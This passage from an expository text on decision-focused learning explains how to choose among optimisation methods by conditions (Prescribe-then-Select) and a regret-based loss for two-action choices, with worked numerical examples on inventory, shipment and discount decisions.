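The best method also depends on the number of trusted records. In a test with 500 training records and between 5 and 150 trusted ones, equal weights did best with few trusted records, reweighting with an intermediate number, and training on the trusted records alone with many. The theory predicts this pattern by comparing upper bounds on regret. However, it assumes that each error shifts the recorded costs in a fixed direction related to a decision boundary, whereas the noise in these tests had no preferred direction.

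In *A Note on Task-Aware Loss via Reweighing Prediction Loss by Decision-Regret*, Lawless and Zhou (2022) had already weighted squared errors by decision regret, but their method did not deal with corrupted records.

### Different methods for different days

Model selection chooses one method for all conditions, so it can discard a method that does well only in some of them. Suppose plugging in a forecast costs a shop 27 on ordinary days and 60 on holidays, while SAA costs 30 and 40. If one day in ten is a holiday, the average cost is 30.3 for the forecast and 31 for SAA. Using the forecast on ordinary days and SAA on holidays lowers the average to 28.3.

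In *Prescribe-then-Select*, Iglesias, Villalobos Carballo and Bertsimas learn such a rule from the log. Their library has six methods: SAA, three that plug in a point prediction (from nearest neighbours, a random forest or a neural network), and two that optimise over past outcomes, with weights from nearest neighbours or a forest. The procedure has four steps.

1. Divide the log into five parts. Fit all six methods on four parts and record what each one's decisions would have cost on every occasion in the fifth. Repeat until each part has been held out once.
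2. For each held-out part, train decision trees that use the covariates to choose the method with the lowest cost. Ten trees per part make 50 in all.
3. Refit the six methods on the whole log.
4. On a new occasion, let the trees vote and use the decision of the winning method.

The final decision comes from a single method, so it satisfies the constraints whenever that method's decisions do. Averaging several methods' decisions would not guarantee this. For example, if half the decisions are to open one warehouse and half are to open another, the average is to half-open both, which is infeasible because a warehouse must be either open or closed.

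The tests used simulated demand that followed different patterns at different times of year, with 100 training logs of each length. In a newsvendor problem with four products sharing storage space, the best method for short logs depended on the product. A forest's point prediction did best for holiday products, whose demand varied little, and weighted nearest neighbours did best for seasonal products. For abrupt summer jumps in demand, the weighted forest was best at every length. The combined rule earned significantly more than any single method with roughly 750 to 1,500 observations. By about 2,000 observations, the weighted forest was best overall and the combined rule matched it.

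In a shipment-planning problem, the gains appeared only above about 1,000 observations and were clearest at 3,000 and 5,000. Weighted nearest neighbours did poorly on average, so ordinary model selection would have discarded it, but the trees used it for early-month and holiday demand, where it was the best method.

These problems favoured the trees because calendar covariates largely determined which demand pattern applied. The forests also had only five trees each, compared with 500 in Bertsimas and Kallus's media study, and larger forests might have reduced the gain from switching. In the newsvendor problem with 5,000 observations, training and running the selection trees took 31 seconds, while solving the optimisation problems took 1,065 seconds. That is a small addition for a planner who would have tested all six methods anyway, but not for a planner who would have used a single method.

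### When the log records only the chosen action

The dispatcher's log records how long both roads took, but a shop that offers discounts to some customers sees what each customer spent either with the discount or without it, but not both. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Black-Box Predict-then-Optimize* (2024) studies this kind of choice between two actions. The usual pipeline fits a model of the reward given the covariates and the action, then picks the action with the higher predicted reward.

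Squared error is a poor guide to this choice when rewards vary much more between customers than between actions. Suppose a customer would bring in 52 with a discount and 50 without. A model that predicts 51 either way has a squared error of 1, but its predictions don't favour offering the discount. A model that predicts 62 with the discount and 60 without has a squared error of 100, but its predictions lead to the right action. A flexible model with unlimited data would get both the reward level and the difference between actions right, but a limited model trained on squared error will mostly fit the large differences between customers.

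The paper replaces squared error with a loss it calls Empirical Soft Regret. It matches each record with a similar one in which the shop took the other action. Write $y_1$ and $y_0$ for the two recorded rewards, with and without the discount, and $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_0$ for the predictions. Ranking the actions wrongly loses $|y_1-y_0|$. To give this loss a slope, we can replace the jump between right and wrong with a smooth curve:

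$$\frac{|y_1-y_0|}{1+\exp\big(k\,s\,(\hat y_1-\hat y_0)\big)},$$

where $s$ is $1$ if $y_1>y_0$ and $-1$ otherwise, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. With rewards of 52 and 50 and $k=2$, the loss is 1 for a model that predicts no difference, 0.24 for one that favours the discount by 1, and 1.76 for one that favours no discount by 1. Only the predicted difference matters, so training no longer spends effort on the overall level of spending.

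Noise in the rewards does limited harm. If $g=1/(1+e^{-k(\hat y_1-\hat y_0)})$, the loss equals $\max(y_1-y_0,0)-(y_1-y_0)\,g$. The model affects only $g$, so on average the loss favours the action with the higher mean reward, even if the other action often has the higher reward in individual pairs.

This relies on the two customers in a pair being comparable. If the shop gave discounts mainly to customers who were about to leave, for reasons missing from the log, the difference in rewards partly reflects which customers received the discount, as well as the discount's effect. Close matches are also hard to find when there are many covariates. The paper proves that regret approaches the lowest the model class can achieve, but only for data that already come in pairs, not for pairs built by matching nearest neighbours.

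In tests on news recommendation and personalised healthcare, the new loss led to better decisions than established methods for estimating the effects of actions. The healthcare data came from a programme for infants, but the outcomes were simulated so that the results of both actions were known. Adding 100 to both predictions for a customer leaves the loss unchanged, so the shop can't use the predicted rewards as a sales forecast. Other models trained for decisions have the same limitation.
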